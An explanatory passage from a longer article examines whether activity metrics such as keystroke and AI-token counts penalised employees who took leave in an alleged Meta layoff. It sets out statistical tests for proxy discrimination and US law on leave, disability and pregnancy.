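Farah, another invented employee at Carla's company, has a wrist injury and writes her code and documents with dictation software. She gets as much done as Dan. But if the company counts keystrokes and the logger picks up little beyond her corrections, she might register 30 units a day to his 100. Over 130 days her total would be 3,900, barely half of Carla's, even though she worked every day. The plaintiffs' phrase about output "reduced by a disability" doesn't quite cover Farah, because her output hasn't fallen.

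Gita is pregnant and works six hours a day instead of eight, as an accommodation. She produces 75 units a day and finishes with 9,750, below Erik's 10,400, even though she produces 12.5 units an hour and he produces 10. If she had kept her eight-hour schedule but spent half a day each week at medical appointments, she would have lost the equivalent of 13 days and finished with 11,700. Some of those hours might legally be protected leave, but a system that tracks attendance by the day would record her as present throughout.

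Removing leave days from the formula doesn't help Farah or Gita, who have no leave days. Farah needs a measure that captures dictated work, and Gita needs one that allows for her hours. The case of someone in pain or with severe nausea is harder, because she may produce less per hour, and then the score is accurate. Whether an employer may hold that against her is a legal question.

Human evaluators seem to reward hours as well. Okuyama, Murooka and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Unpacking the Child Penalty Using Personnel Data*, studied the records of a Japanese manufacturer with about 4,000 regular workers, where nearly 80% of mothers cut their hours until their children turned 12. At the lowest job rank, shorter hours led to lower annual evaluations, which limited promotion. The link between hours and evaluations faded at higher ranks. Most new parents at the firm were in the lowest rank, where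 hours affected evaluations most.

In the Marine Corps study, Healy and Heissel also looked at men without children whose records showed a medical event, such as a stress fracture or the discovery of a tumour, that put them on restricted duty for between 30 days and six months. Two years later, their supervisors rated them 0.1 standard deviations below similar men. The researchers take this as a sign that discrimination against mothers in particular does not fully explain the mothers' decline. Supervisors may still have been marking down anyone with a medical limitation.

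Figures from the British civil service show a similar pattern but are cruder. In an older analysis by the union Prospect, managers told 12.9% of staff with a declared disability that they must improve, compared with 7.7% of other staff. They gave the top grade to 14.8% of those with a declared disability and 22.2% of the rest. Only 14.1% of part-time staff got the top grade, according to Civil Service World's *Performance management may be discriminating against BME, disabled and part-time civil servants*. These raw percentages do not show whether the staff were in comparable jobs, or how much of the gap came from the way managers measured their work.

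### What would break the chain

Leave could have led to someone's layoff in this way only if the company scored individuals, the absence lowered that person's score, and the score reached the people choosing whom to lay off, either directly or through a rating. The person must also have been close enough to the cutoff for the lower score to change the outcome.

If Meta did pause its scores during leave, Carla's 70 days would count as 100 units each, and she would get the same 20 activity points as Dan. Pausing would remove the zeros, but it would not correct for a slow return, a missed tool or a keystroke count that ignores dictation.

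In Meta's defence, Linh Doan, a human resources director at the company, declared to the court that "human business leaders" made the termination decisions using "documented, neutral criteria", Black reports. If those leaders never saw a keystroke total, a token dashboard or a ranking built from either, such data could not have influenced them directly. It could still have influenced them through performance ratings, if the managers who wrote the ratings had looked at it. If the leaders did see a ranking, Holland & Hart propose asking whether they knew how the system had produced it, whether they had real authority to override it, and whether anyone had accounted for protected absences.

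The audit the plaintiffs want would test much of this directly. As Finet describes it, the auditor would examine the inputs and weights, recompute the selection scores without the effects of leave and accommodation, and identify any plaintiff whose selection the new scores no longer support. Carla's score would rise from 72.8 to 82, above the cutoff of 75. A colleague whose score rose from 60 to 69 would also have lost about 9 points to leave, but would have been laid off anyway.

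## Testing whether a metric stands in for leave, pregnancy or disability

The audit the plaintiffs want requires the records and components of a scoring system, if Meta had one. Some simpler tests need only counts of the people a company kept and laid off. Before running any of these tests, it helps to define "proxy" precisely enough to check whether a metric is one.

### A definition that can be checked

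*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by two conditions. A quantity that a program computes must be strongly associated with the protected trait, and that same quantity must causally influence the program's output. An activity total that closely tracks leave but plays no part in a layoff decision meets only the first condition.

They measure association with this formula:

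d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

X is the metric being tested and Z is the protected trait. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other.

An invented company has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom took protected leave. Its software flags 90 of the 100 leave-takers and 45 of the other 900 staff for low activity. The flag scores only about 0.34 even though it separates the two groups well, so a score far below 1 can still indicate a serious proxy.

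To measure influence, an auditor replaces the suspect value in one person's record with that of another randomly chosen person, leaves everything else alone and reruns the program. The influence is the share of such swaps that change the decision. In the earlier example, replacing Carla's activity total with Dan's moved her above the cutoff, so this swap would count. A program has proxy use if association and influence both reach minimum levels the auditor has set.

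Other researchers define the problem purely in terms of cause. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), a system is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value never changes the probabilities of its decisions. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) writes this as:

P(Y | do(R = r)) = P(Y | do(R = r′)) for all values r and r′

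Y is the decision, R is the proxy, and "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. If R is the number of days with recorded activity, Carla's chance of losing her job would have to be the same with 70 days as with 130.

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares these and other definitions and warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", because so many features have some association with a protected trait. Almost any count of work falls when a person is away, so a test based on association alone would flag nearly all such counts as proxies. The dispute at Meta is about whether the tracking metrics influenced who was laid off.

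*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) attributes a narrower legal definition to Prince and Schwarcz. That definition covers only measures that are useful for prediction because of their link to the protected trait. A company that mistook absence for low productivity might fall outside it, since past leave doesn't necessarily predict how well someone will work next year. The broader definition suits this case better because the harm to the employee would be the same either way.

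### Why deleting the leave field is not enough

A company might remove leave dates and medical information from its data before scoring anyone. Tschantz notes that researchers have little faith in this approach, because machine learning can recreate a hidden attribute from the data that remains. Even without machine learning, Carla's 60 blank days lower her total whether or not the file has a column labelled "leave".

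According to *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, leaving out the field works when it has no causal effect on any of the remaining features. Leave clearly affects keystrokes, tokens and code submitted, and may affect ratings too.

Deleting leave dates also makes the problem harder to find. Without them, nobody can exclude the blank days from a score or compare how leave-takers fared, and the detection method that Datta and colleagues propose needs data on the protected trait. It makes more sense to hide leave records from the managers choosing whom to cut, but let the people who adjust and check the scores use them.

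### Comparing layoff rates

Suppose the invented company lays off 100 of its 1,000 staff, and 20 of them are leave-takers.

| | Staff | Laid off | Layoff rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took leave | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Took no leave | 900 | 80 | 8.9% | 91.1% |

Leave-takers lost their jobs at 2.25 times the rate of everyone else. To see whether luck could explain that, imagine that the company had drawn 100 names from a hat. On average, 10 would have been leave-takers, and the standard deviation of that number is:

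√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 900/999) ≈ 2.85

The actual number, 20, is 10 above the average, or about 3.5 standard deviations. Courts and statisticians commonly begin to doubt that a difference is due to chance when it reaches two or three standard deviations.

For small groups, an auditor should use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly. The consultancy DCI Consulting describes it as generally more accurate than the standard-deviation method for small numbers. Even in this example, the exact test gives about a 1 in 900 chance that a random draw would include 20 or more leave-takers, while the usual bell-curve approximation gives 1 in 4,500. Luck is an unlikely explanation either way, but in a department of 30 people the choice of test could change the conclusion.

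The analyst also needs to decide, before looking at the results, how recently someone must have been away to count as a leave-taker. An analyst who tries several time windows and reports the one with the biggest gap will eventually report a gap that is due to chance.

### How the four-fifths rule can miss the gap

The best-known rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024).

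The rule is easy to apply to hiring, where people want to be selected. For layoffs, the HR software company Mitratech describes the classic analysis as a comparison of retention rates. In the invented company, that gives 80% ÷ 91.1% = 0.88, which passes. Comparing layoff rates for the same people and decisions gives 8.9% ÷ 20% = 0.44, which would fail badly.

When a company cuts a small share of its staff, the retention version detects only very large gaps in layoff rates. The invented company could have laid off 26 of its 100 leave-takers, more than three times the rate for everyone else, and still passed. Any group that loses no more than a fifth of its members will pass, even if nobody else loses a job, because its retention rate is at least 80% and no other group's can exceed 100%.

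The rule also produces false alarms. In Mitratech's example, a company keeps 8 of 13 men and 8 of 17 women, or 62% and 47%. The ratio is 0.76, so the company fails the rule, but the difference is only about 0.8 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. In the simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, the rule often flagged a disparity when there was no underlying difference between the groups, and adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms.

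Under the guidelines, smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small. A company that laid off leave-takers at more than double the normal rate therefore couldn't rely on the 0.88 ratio alone.

However, the guidelines concern race, sex and ethnicity, so applying the rule to leave or disability uses only its arithmetic. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also called the guidelines unconstitutional in June, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

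Equal rates do not prove that a metric is harmless. Under the guidelines, agencies usually leave the separate parts of a selection process alone if the overall result shows no adverse impact. Datta and colleagues describe an imaginary bank that uses postcodes in place of race to refuse loans, then hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to accept them. An employer could similarly penalise leave in its scores, then take a few other leave-takers off the layoff list to even out the totals. Those still on the list because of their scores would still lose their jobs.

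### Comparing people in the same team, job and level

A significant gap may have a cause other than a metric. For example, the invented company might have mostly cut its hardware division, where many of the leave-takers happened to work.

| | Leave-takers laid off | Others laid off |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware division | 18 of 60 (30%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| Rest of the company | 2 of 40 (5%) | 38 of 760 (5%) |
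| Whole company | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |

The totals are the same as before, but leave made no difference within any part of the company. This could easily matter at Meta, where some teams reportedly lost 30–40% of their members.

An analyst can correct for this by calculating how many leave-takers would have lost their jobs in each part of the company if leave had made no difference, then adding up the results. Here that is 60 × 30% + 40 × 5% = 20, the same as the actual number. If 28 had lost their jobs, the analyst would have eight more losses to explain. A real analysis would group people by team, job and level. Many of these groups would have only one or two leave-takers, too few to reveal a pattern on their own, so the analyst needs to add them together.

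US courts also expect comparisons of like with like. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion recounts that, in a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court rejected a claim based only on the different racial make-up of cannery and non-cannery jobs and required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. The Office's opinion argues for narrowing disparate-impact claims in general, but most statisticians would agree with it about comparing like with like.

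A comparison within teams can also hide an effect. If leaders picked the hardware division for its low average AI usage, and usage was low because 60 of its 200 members had been away, then leave influenced the choice of division, but the table would still show equal rates.

### When ratings carry the effect

The same table could group staff by performance rating instead of division, with low-rated staff in the first row and everyone else in the second. Sixty of the 100 leave-takers have low ratings, compared with 140 of the other 900 staff (16%). Within each row, leave-takers and other staff lost their jobs at the same rate.

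Even with this result, leave could have caused layoffs through the ratings, if managers gave people low ratings because they had been away. The company could still present the result as proof that ratings, not leave, explain the layoffs. If leave-takers had received low ratings only as often as their colleagues did, about nine of them would have been on the list instead of 20, and controlling for ratings hides that entire difference.

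The two tables contain identical numbers, so no statistical test on those numbers can distinguish them. The analyst has to know whether each factor was set before or after the leave. An employee's division is usually settled before the leave begins, so controlling for it is reasonable. A rating given afterwards may be a result of the leave. Job level can raise the same problem, since one of the plaintiffs says Meta demoted him after medical leave.

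This matters in the Meta case because the company says past performance ratings were one of its criteria. If it defends itself with an analysis that controls for the latest ratings, a finding of no difference would be weak evidence. Controlling for each person's last rating before their leave would be better. The analyst could also check whether ratings fell after leave relative to those of similar colleagues over the same months.

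Leaving ratings out can also mislead, because some people who took leave may have performed worse for reasons unrelated to their leave. It is best to report the results with and without ratings and explain the difference, since the choice to report only one version may determine the conclusion.

### Rescoring the list

Layoff rates can show that too many people who took leave lost their jobs, but not which of them would otherwise have kept their jobs. An auditor can identify those people by rescoring employees, if the company used a formula and kept its data.

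1. Recompute the original scores from the saved data and check that they reproduce the ranking the company used. If they don't, the auditor is testing some other system.
2. Remove each person's leave days from their activity total and from the number of days the formula divides it by.
3. Rerun the ranking with the same weights and the same number of layoffs.
4. Record who drops off the list and who takes their places.
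5. Repeat the exercise on people who took no leave, removing random periods of similar length. Some names near the cutoff will change simply because there is less data about them, and the auditor needs to know how many.

Suppose eight of the 20 leave-takers drop off the list. The company still wants 100 layoffs, so eight people who took no leave replace them. The layoff rates become 12% for leave-takers and 9.8% for everyone else, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which could well be chance. The other 12 leave-takers would have been on the list anyway.

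The first comparison of rates implied about 11 more layoffs among leave-takers than their colleagues' rate would have produced. Rescoring accounts for eight of them. The other three may be due to chance, or they may reflect a slow return to work or a rating that fell after the leave. Removing the leave days does not eliminate either of those last two effects.

A recent method for auditing hiring software has a similar limit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) examines individual decisions because a group-level finding shows that a problem exists, but people contest their own rejections. The method estimates how much each feature contributed to a decision and links those estimates to the four-fifths ratio. Correcting the decisions improved the ratio substantially, but a gap between the groups remained because features that measured merit were also correlated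 with the protected trait. Performance ratings could have the same effect in a layoff.

Rescoring requires a formula, and there may not have been one, since Meta says that human leaders made the choices. An auditor could still check whether the layoff rate rises with the length of leave. If the gap arose because days on leave counted as zeros, people who missed 12 weeks of the review period should have been laid off more often than people who missed two, and people whose leave ended before the period began should have been laid off at about the same rate as everyone else. Managers who disliked people taking leave might produce a different pattern, although they could also dislike long leaves more than short ones.

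### The data each test needs

| Test | Data needed | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff rates | Leave dates and layoff decisions for all staff | The employer, and any outside firm that administers leave |
| Comparison within teams | The same, plus each person's team, job and level before the layoffs | The employer |
| Effect through ratings | Ratings from before and after each leave | The employer; workers may have their own |
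| Rescoring | Activity data, formula, weights, cutoff and final list | The employer, if it kept them, and perhaps its software suppliers |
| Swapping one person's value for another's | A working copy of the scoring program, plus data on all staff | The employer |

An employee who suspects a problem cannot run any of these tests alone. Datta and colleagues also assume that the company cooperates and does not try to evade detection, which is a strong assumption in a lawsuit.

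Leave is the easiest to test because payroll and leave systems record its dates. Pregnancy may not appear in records until someone requests leave or an accommodation. Many people with disabilities never tell their employer, so an analyst will count some of them in the comparison group, which makes any real gap look smaller. Disability data may also become scarcer, since DLA Piper's *US federal* reports that federal contractors had to stop using the government's disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026.

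Public reporting doesn't show whether a metric stands in for leave, pregnancy or disability. The annual EEO-1 workforce report, which the EEOC also wants to abolish, breaks down staff by job category, sex, race and national origin, according to National Law Review. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use for employment decisions. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the auditors compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, separately and in combination. A tool that penalised everyone who took medical leave could pass if men and women of every race took it about equally often.

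*Pramana* (2026) proposes that hiring software save its evidence and sources at the time of each decision, because auditors of a closed system otherwise have to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs. For a layoff, that would mean keeping a copy of the inputs and scores as they stood on the day managers made their choices. Activity data changes daily and companies delete old logs, so a score recomputed months later may not match the one managers saw.

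### What 26 plaintiffs can show

The 26 plaintiffs came together because they all had a recent history of leave or accommodation, so that shared history is less striking than it would be in 26 people picked at random from the roughly 8,000 laid off.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of Meta's about 80,000 employees had recently taken leave. If Meta laid them off at the same 10% rate as everyone else, 1,000 of them would have lost their jobs. At a 20% rate, 2,000 would have, and at 5%, 500. Lawyers could assemble a similar list of 26 plaintiffs in all three cases, even the last, where leave-takers were less likely than their colleagues to be laid off.

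The 26 could still provide good evidence about how the selection worked. If Meta kept individual scores, an auditor could check whether each person's score fell during leave and whether they would have stayed off the layoff list without the drop. But if 15 of the 26 came off the list after rescoring, the same proportion couldn't be assumed for all the leave-takers Meta laid off, because people with the strongest grounds for suspicion are probably the most likely to sue.

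Meta has not published how many employees had taken leave within a chosen period, or how many of those it laid off. Since the approximate totals are already public, these two numbers would be enough to estimate basic layoff rates for employees who had taken leave and those who had not.

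## What US law forbids when leave lowers a score

Under the FMLA, an employee can win a claim like the ones against Meta by showing that her own leave counted against her, even if everyone else who took leave kept their job. She doesn't necessarily need layoff rates for the whole workforce, though other claims do depend on comparing groups. Sellers counts 21 causes of action in the complaint, brought under the FMLA, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act and various state laws.

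### The "negative factor" rule

The central FMLA rule is a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 825.220(c), which bars employers from treating FMLA leave as a "negative factor" in decisions about someone's job. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the text as current on 10 July 2026, three days before the Meta suit, under the title *Protection for employees who request leave or otherwise assert FMLA rights*. The regulation gives hiring, promotions and discipline as examples and does not mention layoffs, but courts apply the rule to them too.

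In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court region that includes California, an employee must prove that her protected leave was more likely than not a negative factor in the decision to dismiss her. She can use circumstantial evidence and doesn't have to show that anyone meant to punish her. The employer's good faith is not a defence. These rules matter when a score counts days away as zeros because nobody thought about leave.

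The same regulation also treats discouraging someone from taking leave as interference, and it does not let employees trade away their future right to leave for another benefit. A manager allegedly offered a favourable performance letter in return for a dropped leave application, which would be a problem under both provisions with or without a scoring system.

The regulation forbids counting leave against people but does not require a review, so a company could comply by using a formula that properly excludes days of leave. The plaintiffs go further, saying Meta should have paused its system for an "individualized, leave- and accommodation-neutral review that the law requires", as quoted by CBS News.

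### Liu v. Amway: a low evaluation during maternity leave

The closest California precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Xin Liu v. Amway Corporation* (2003). Xin Liu was one of four scientists in her department, and her evaluation score of 3.1 was one of the two highest there. She went on maternity leave in June 1998. Her new supervisor, Kha Tran, took over her work, which he said filled about 30% of his time. He repeatedly refused to extend her leave.

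In October, while Liu was still away, Tran gave her a score of 2.52, which was 19% lower than six months earlier and the lowest in the department. He gave her the minimum mark in several categories, including written communication, where she had previously excelled. He gave no other employee a minimum mark that year. Amway was cutting jobs at the time, and the manager mainly responsible for choosing whom to dismiss chose Liu, relying on the overall scores and supervisors' recommendations.

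A judge ruled for Amway without a trial. The appeals court did not decide whether Amway had broken the law, but it reversed that ruling on the FMLA claims because a jury could conclude that Tran had considered Liu's leave when he scored her. The appeals judges pointed to the drop in her score, his remarks about the leave, the timing, and vague categories such as "being upbeat".

The decision weakens any defence that rests only on human sign-off. The claim against Amway survived because the person who made the final choice had relied on a score that may have reflected the leave. Meta says past performance ratings were among its criteria, so a plaintiff whose rating fell after a leave could make the same argument.

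The Liu decision is less helpful on keystrokes or tokens, because Liu's evidence was about a supervisor's attitude and subjective marks, and a token count doesn't reflect a supervisor's attitude. Employers can also point to later cases that went the other way. The Ninth Circuit (2019) applied the same test to a dismissed employee named Williams and ruled for her employer.

### Pagel v. TIN: targets that ignore absence

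The Seventh Circuit's *Pagel v. TIN Inc* (2012) comes closer to the problem of a score calculated by formula. Jeff Pagel sold packaging and missed work in summer 2006 for tests and treatment of a blocked artery. His supervisor criticised his sales figures and daily number of sales calls, and faulted him for missing reporting deadlines on days when he was receiving medical care. Pagel said that the daily averages included days he had spent in treatment, which is the same error as dividing Carla's 7,000 units by 130 days instead of 70. The company fired him after a day of observed sales calls, arranged at one day's notice, went poorly.

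The judges said that an employer doesn't have to lower its performance standards for the time an employee is at work, but may have to adjust them to avoid penalising the employee for being absent on protected leave. An activity target of 100 units for each day at work is therefore lawful, but it may not be lawful to hold someone who was on leave for 12 weeks out of 26 to an unadjusted target of 13,000 units for the whole period.

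In the Seventh Circuit case *Wayland v. OSF Healthcare System* (2024), Marianne Wayland, a manager, said she had missed more than six weeks out of about 30, while her employer put it at ten days. The company had told her that she had "no choice" but to meet its deadlines. The majority wrote that, on her account, a jury could find that the employer had demanded 100% of the work in 80% of the time. As in Liu's case, the court sent the dispute back without finding the company liable.

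One judge dissented. He accepted that dismissing someone for missing targets that were not adjusted for leave may be unlawful, but he thought Wayland's leave had not caused her dismissal. She had taken most of it before 2019, and the problems that led to her dismissal came later, when she was working almost full time. Meta could make the same argument against a plaintiff whose leave ended a year or more before the layoffs, unless a score or rating from the leave period was still in use.

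These Seventh Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in Illinois, where at least one plaintiff lives, but are only persuasive in California. An employer there can still argue that it looked at output and did not consider leave. I expect that argument to be weak when output fell only because of the days on leave, since accepting it would let employers penalise leave freely as long as they used a formula.

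If a bonus depends on a goal such as hours worked or products sold, and an employee misses the goal because of FMLA leave, the employer may refuse to pay it, provided it treats comparable non-FMLA leave the same way (eCFR, section 825.215). But that exception concerns pay and probably does not extend to dismissal. The plaintiffs allege that vacation also lowered scores, which might help Meta in a dispute about bonuses. Under the negative-factor rule, however, treating vacation the same way does not excuse counting FMLA leave against an employee.

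Under the same section, if leave kept an employee from attending a course she needs to remain qualified for her job, the employer must give her a reasonable opportunity to take it after she returns. An AI-adoption badge probably isn't a job qualification in this sense, so someone who came back to unfamiliar tools would have to rely on the negative-factor rule instead.

### "We would have laid her off anyway"

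The employer's best answer to an FMLA claim is section 825.216(a), which gives someone on leave no greater right to her job than if she had kept working. If the company closes her whole team, it can dismiss her too. But the employer must prove that it would have laid her off during the leave period anyway.

Carla's score rises from 72.8 to 82 once her leave is excluded, so she would defeat this defence if the cutoff were 75 but not if it were 85. The colleague whose score rose only from 60 to 69 would lose at either cutoff. Leave lowered that score, but the Ninth Circuit (2008), following the Supreme Court, said in a case against T-Mobile that the FMLA gives an employee no relief unless the violation harmed them.

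Not every court divides the burden of proof as the regulation does. Under the model jury instructions in the Seventh Circuit's *Draft of Chapter 10 for Public Comment*, the employer presents evidence that it would have laid the employee off anyway, and she must then prove that she would have kept her job. This difference could decide a case in which the original scores no longer exist, because whoever must prove what the ranking would have been is likely to lose.

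Two older cases show what makes the defence convincing. SHRM, a human resources association, describes *Button v. Dakota, Minnesota & Eastern Railroad*, in which a court upheld the layoff of a supervisor who had taken FMLA leave. Her qualifications were weaker than her colleagues', nobody at the selection meeting had criticised her leave, and three of the people the company kept had also taken leave. In *Hodgens v. General Dynamics*, the employee had ranked eighth of ten one year and seventh of eleven the next. The Ninth Circuit later contrasted his case with Liu's because two years of poor evaluations had weakened his claim that he was laid off for taking leave.

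Meta would therefore have its strongest defence against plaintiffs who had low ratings before their leave or worked in teams that it closed, and its weakest against someone whose strong ratings fell sharply after leave and whose colleagues in the same job were not laid off.

An employer could also challenge the negative-factor rule. In Liu's case, the judges deferred to the Labor Department's interpretation of the FMLA under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The Third Circuit had earlier decided that the department had the authority to issue the rule, according to HR Daily Advisor. But the Supreme Court said that past decisions based on *Chevron* remain precedents, so Liu's case still binds federal trial judges in California.

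### Disability: the salesperson who was away for five months

The ADA requires employers to give qualified workers with disabilities reasonable accommodations, including leave when needed, unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. An employee has to show that she has a disability, that she can do the job with or without an accommodation, and that her employer denied her one or penalised her for using it.

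The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002) contains the most useful examples. In one, a company compares its salespeople's sales over a year and automatically dismisses anyone more than 25% below the median. A salesperson who took five months of leave as an accommodation falls below that cutoff and loses her job. The EEOC considers this both retaliation and a denial of accommodation, because the company ignored the reason for her lower sales and did not prorate them.

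If she had sold at the median pace in the seven months she worked, her annual total would still have been about 42% below the median. To keep her job, she would have needed to sell about 29% more than the median in each of those months.

In another example, a company carrying out a layoff decides to dismiss everyone who has missed more than four weeks in the past year, and one employee has missed five weeks for treatment of his disability. The EEOC says the company cannot count those five weeks. The EEOC's *Employer-Provided Leave and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2016) applies the same principle to appraisals. If an employee was on leave for three months, her supervisor should evaluate her productivity in the months she worked and should not mark her down for quotas she missed while away.

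The EEOC's 2002 accommodation guidance still stands. By its own terms, it remains in effect until the agency rescinds or replaces it, and the copy on the agency's website in August 2026 had no rescission notice. The EEOC has been withdrawing other guidance, however. Paretti reports in *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment* that the commission voted two to one in January 2026 to rescind its guidance on workplace harassment. The accommodation guidance is the agency's interpretation of the ADA, and a judge or arbitrator could disagree with it.

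### Standards for time actually worked

Employers' best argument comes from the same guidance, which says they do not have to lower a production standard, whether for quality or quantity, that they apply uniformly to employees with and without disabilities. A later EEOC guide, *Applying Performance and Conduct Standards to Employees with Disabilities*, repeats that employers can hold everyone to the same performance standards.

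Suppose Carla's company requires 80 units for each day at work. If she returned from leave and produced 60 a day, the company could generally count that against her, even if her illness was the cause. It might first have to offer her equipment, a different schedule or another accommodation to help her reach 80. If she still fell short, the ADA would not normally require the company to accept 60.

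Farah, who dictates her work because of a wrist injury, has a stronger case. She produces as much finished work as Dan, but the keystroke count misses most of it, even though her employer might call the count a production standard. The ADA separately forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, a person with a disability unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity (42 U.S.C. 12112(b)(6)). The provision covers "an individual" as well as a class, so Farah may not need statistics about other people with wrist injuries. Her employer would have to explain why it needs to count keystrokes when it could look at her code.

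Not every Meta plaintiff could rely on the ADA. A father who took parental leave has no disability claim on that basis, and an employee who never disclosed a condition would struggle to show that the company failed to accommodate it.

### Pregnancy: equal treatment and accommodation

The Pregnancy Discrimination Act, a 1978 amendment to Title VII, makes discrimination because of pregnancy or childbirth a form of sex discrimination. It also requires employers to treat women affected by pregnancy the same as other people with a similar ability or inability to work.

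A plaintiff who alleges intentional discrimination must show that pregnancy was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer can respond that it would have made the same decision anyway, but under Title VII this limits the remedies without removing liability. Judge Harry Pregerson set out this test in a partial dissent in Liu's case. The majority did not apply the test because it held that Liu had abandoned her Title VII claims.

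A requirement to treat employees equally gives them little protection against a scoring formula. A company that counts every absence as zero activity, whether for childbirth, a broken leg or a holiday, can say it treated pregnant employees like everyone else, and it would be difficult to prove that pregnancy motivated anyone. A discrimination claim is stronger if the company adjusted scores for some absences but not for maternity leave, or if a manager made remarks like those Tran allegedly made to Liu.

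The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, fills much of this gap. It requires employers to accommodate known limitations related to pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions, unless that would cause undue hardship. It also forbids them to take adverse action against an employee for requesting or using a reasonable accommodation (42 U.S.C. 2000gg-1). The employee doesn't need to have a disability or show that the employer treated a colleague better.

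Gita, who works six hours a day during her pregnancy as an accommodation, has this kind of claim if her employer lays her off because of a total score that is lower only because she works fewer hours. She would have to connect the layoff to the accommodation, and her score per hour would be good evidence. The employer's best defenses would be that it selected her based on other criteria, or that it set a standard for output per hour and she didn't meet it.

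An employee whose severe nausea lowers her hourly output is better protected under this law than under the ADA. She can still qualify if she is temporarily unable to perform an essential part of her job, could do it again in the near future, and the employer can reasonably accommodate her in the meantime. But the employer must know about the limitation. If she says nothing and her output falls, her claim is much weaker.

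### Disparate impact and business necessity

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII doesn't require a motive. The statute sets out the stages in 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k):

1. The employee shows that a particular employment practice has a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
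3. Even if the employer succeeds, the employee can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available and that the employer refused to adopt it.

Leave isn't a protected trait, so a plaintiff claiming disparate impact would have to show that a score harmed women, or women affected by pregnancy, more than others. That could happen if women at Meta took more or longer leave than men. If mothers and fathers took equal amounts of leave and lost equal numbers of jobs, the score could hurt everyone who took leave without having a disparate impact by sex. The four men among the plaintiffs who took parental leave would need another law in any case, most obviously the FMLA.

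The first stage also requires the plaintiff to identify the practice she is challenging. Saying that Meta used AI is too vague, but saying that it added up AI tokens without adjusting for leave would be specific enough. If she can show that the parts of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets her treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter if ratings, token counts and adoption labels fed into one another.

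An employer would have a fairly good argument that performance ratings are job-related. Keystroke counts would be much harder to defend as a measure of engineers' work. To defend token counts, Meta would need better evidence than an executive's impression of his best employee. It could argue that it was reorganising around AI and needed people who used the tools well, but that would justify measuring skill with AI, and a six-month token total also measures how many days someone was at work.

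The third stage may be the most difficult for an employer that used raw totals. An obvious alternative is to divide Carla's output by the 70 days she worked, which takes almost no effort and gives the company a better measure of how she works. An employer could reply that it is hard to reliably score someone with only two weeks of records. That is a fair objection to using the average alone, but a weak reason to count Carla's absence as zeros.

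A successful disparate-impact claim brings less money than a successful intentional-discrimination claim. A court can order reinstatement and back pay, but federal law does not allow compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact (42 U.S.C. 1981a).

### What the April 2025 executive order changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims and sets a policy of eliminating such liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC adopted a policy of closing charges based on disparate impact, and a worker named Cross has sued, arguing that Title VII requires the agency to investigate such charges and try to settle them. Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that represents employers, doubts that one person's case will change the agency's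 priorities.

For an employee, this mostly means losing the EEOC's help with investigating. The EEOC can demand a company's records before anyone goes to court, and it has statisticians to analyse them. Without that help, the employee has to pay for the analysis and wait for a judge or arbitrator to order the company to hand over the records.

The order did not repeal any part of Title VII, and a president cannot do so alone. Employees can still bring their own disparate-impact claims, and Seyfarth Shaw sees the agency's withdrawal as an opening for private suits over hiring technology. In June, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the longstanding disparate-impact guidelines. That opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and DLA Piper advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact despite it.

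Most of the claims against Meta would survive even if disparate-impact liability were abolished, because the negative-factor rule, the duty to accommodate and the ban on intentional discrimination do not depend on it.

### California's rules and New York City's law

Some of California's leave protections are broader than federal law's. The Ninth Circuit noted in Liu's case that state law gave her up to four months of pregnancy disability leave, followed by another 12 weeks to care for her baby. A score that excluded only the 12 weeks of FMLA leave could therefore still penalise a new mother for months of leave that California protects. The state's family-leave law otherwise uses largely the same standards as the FMLA.

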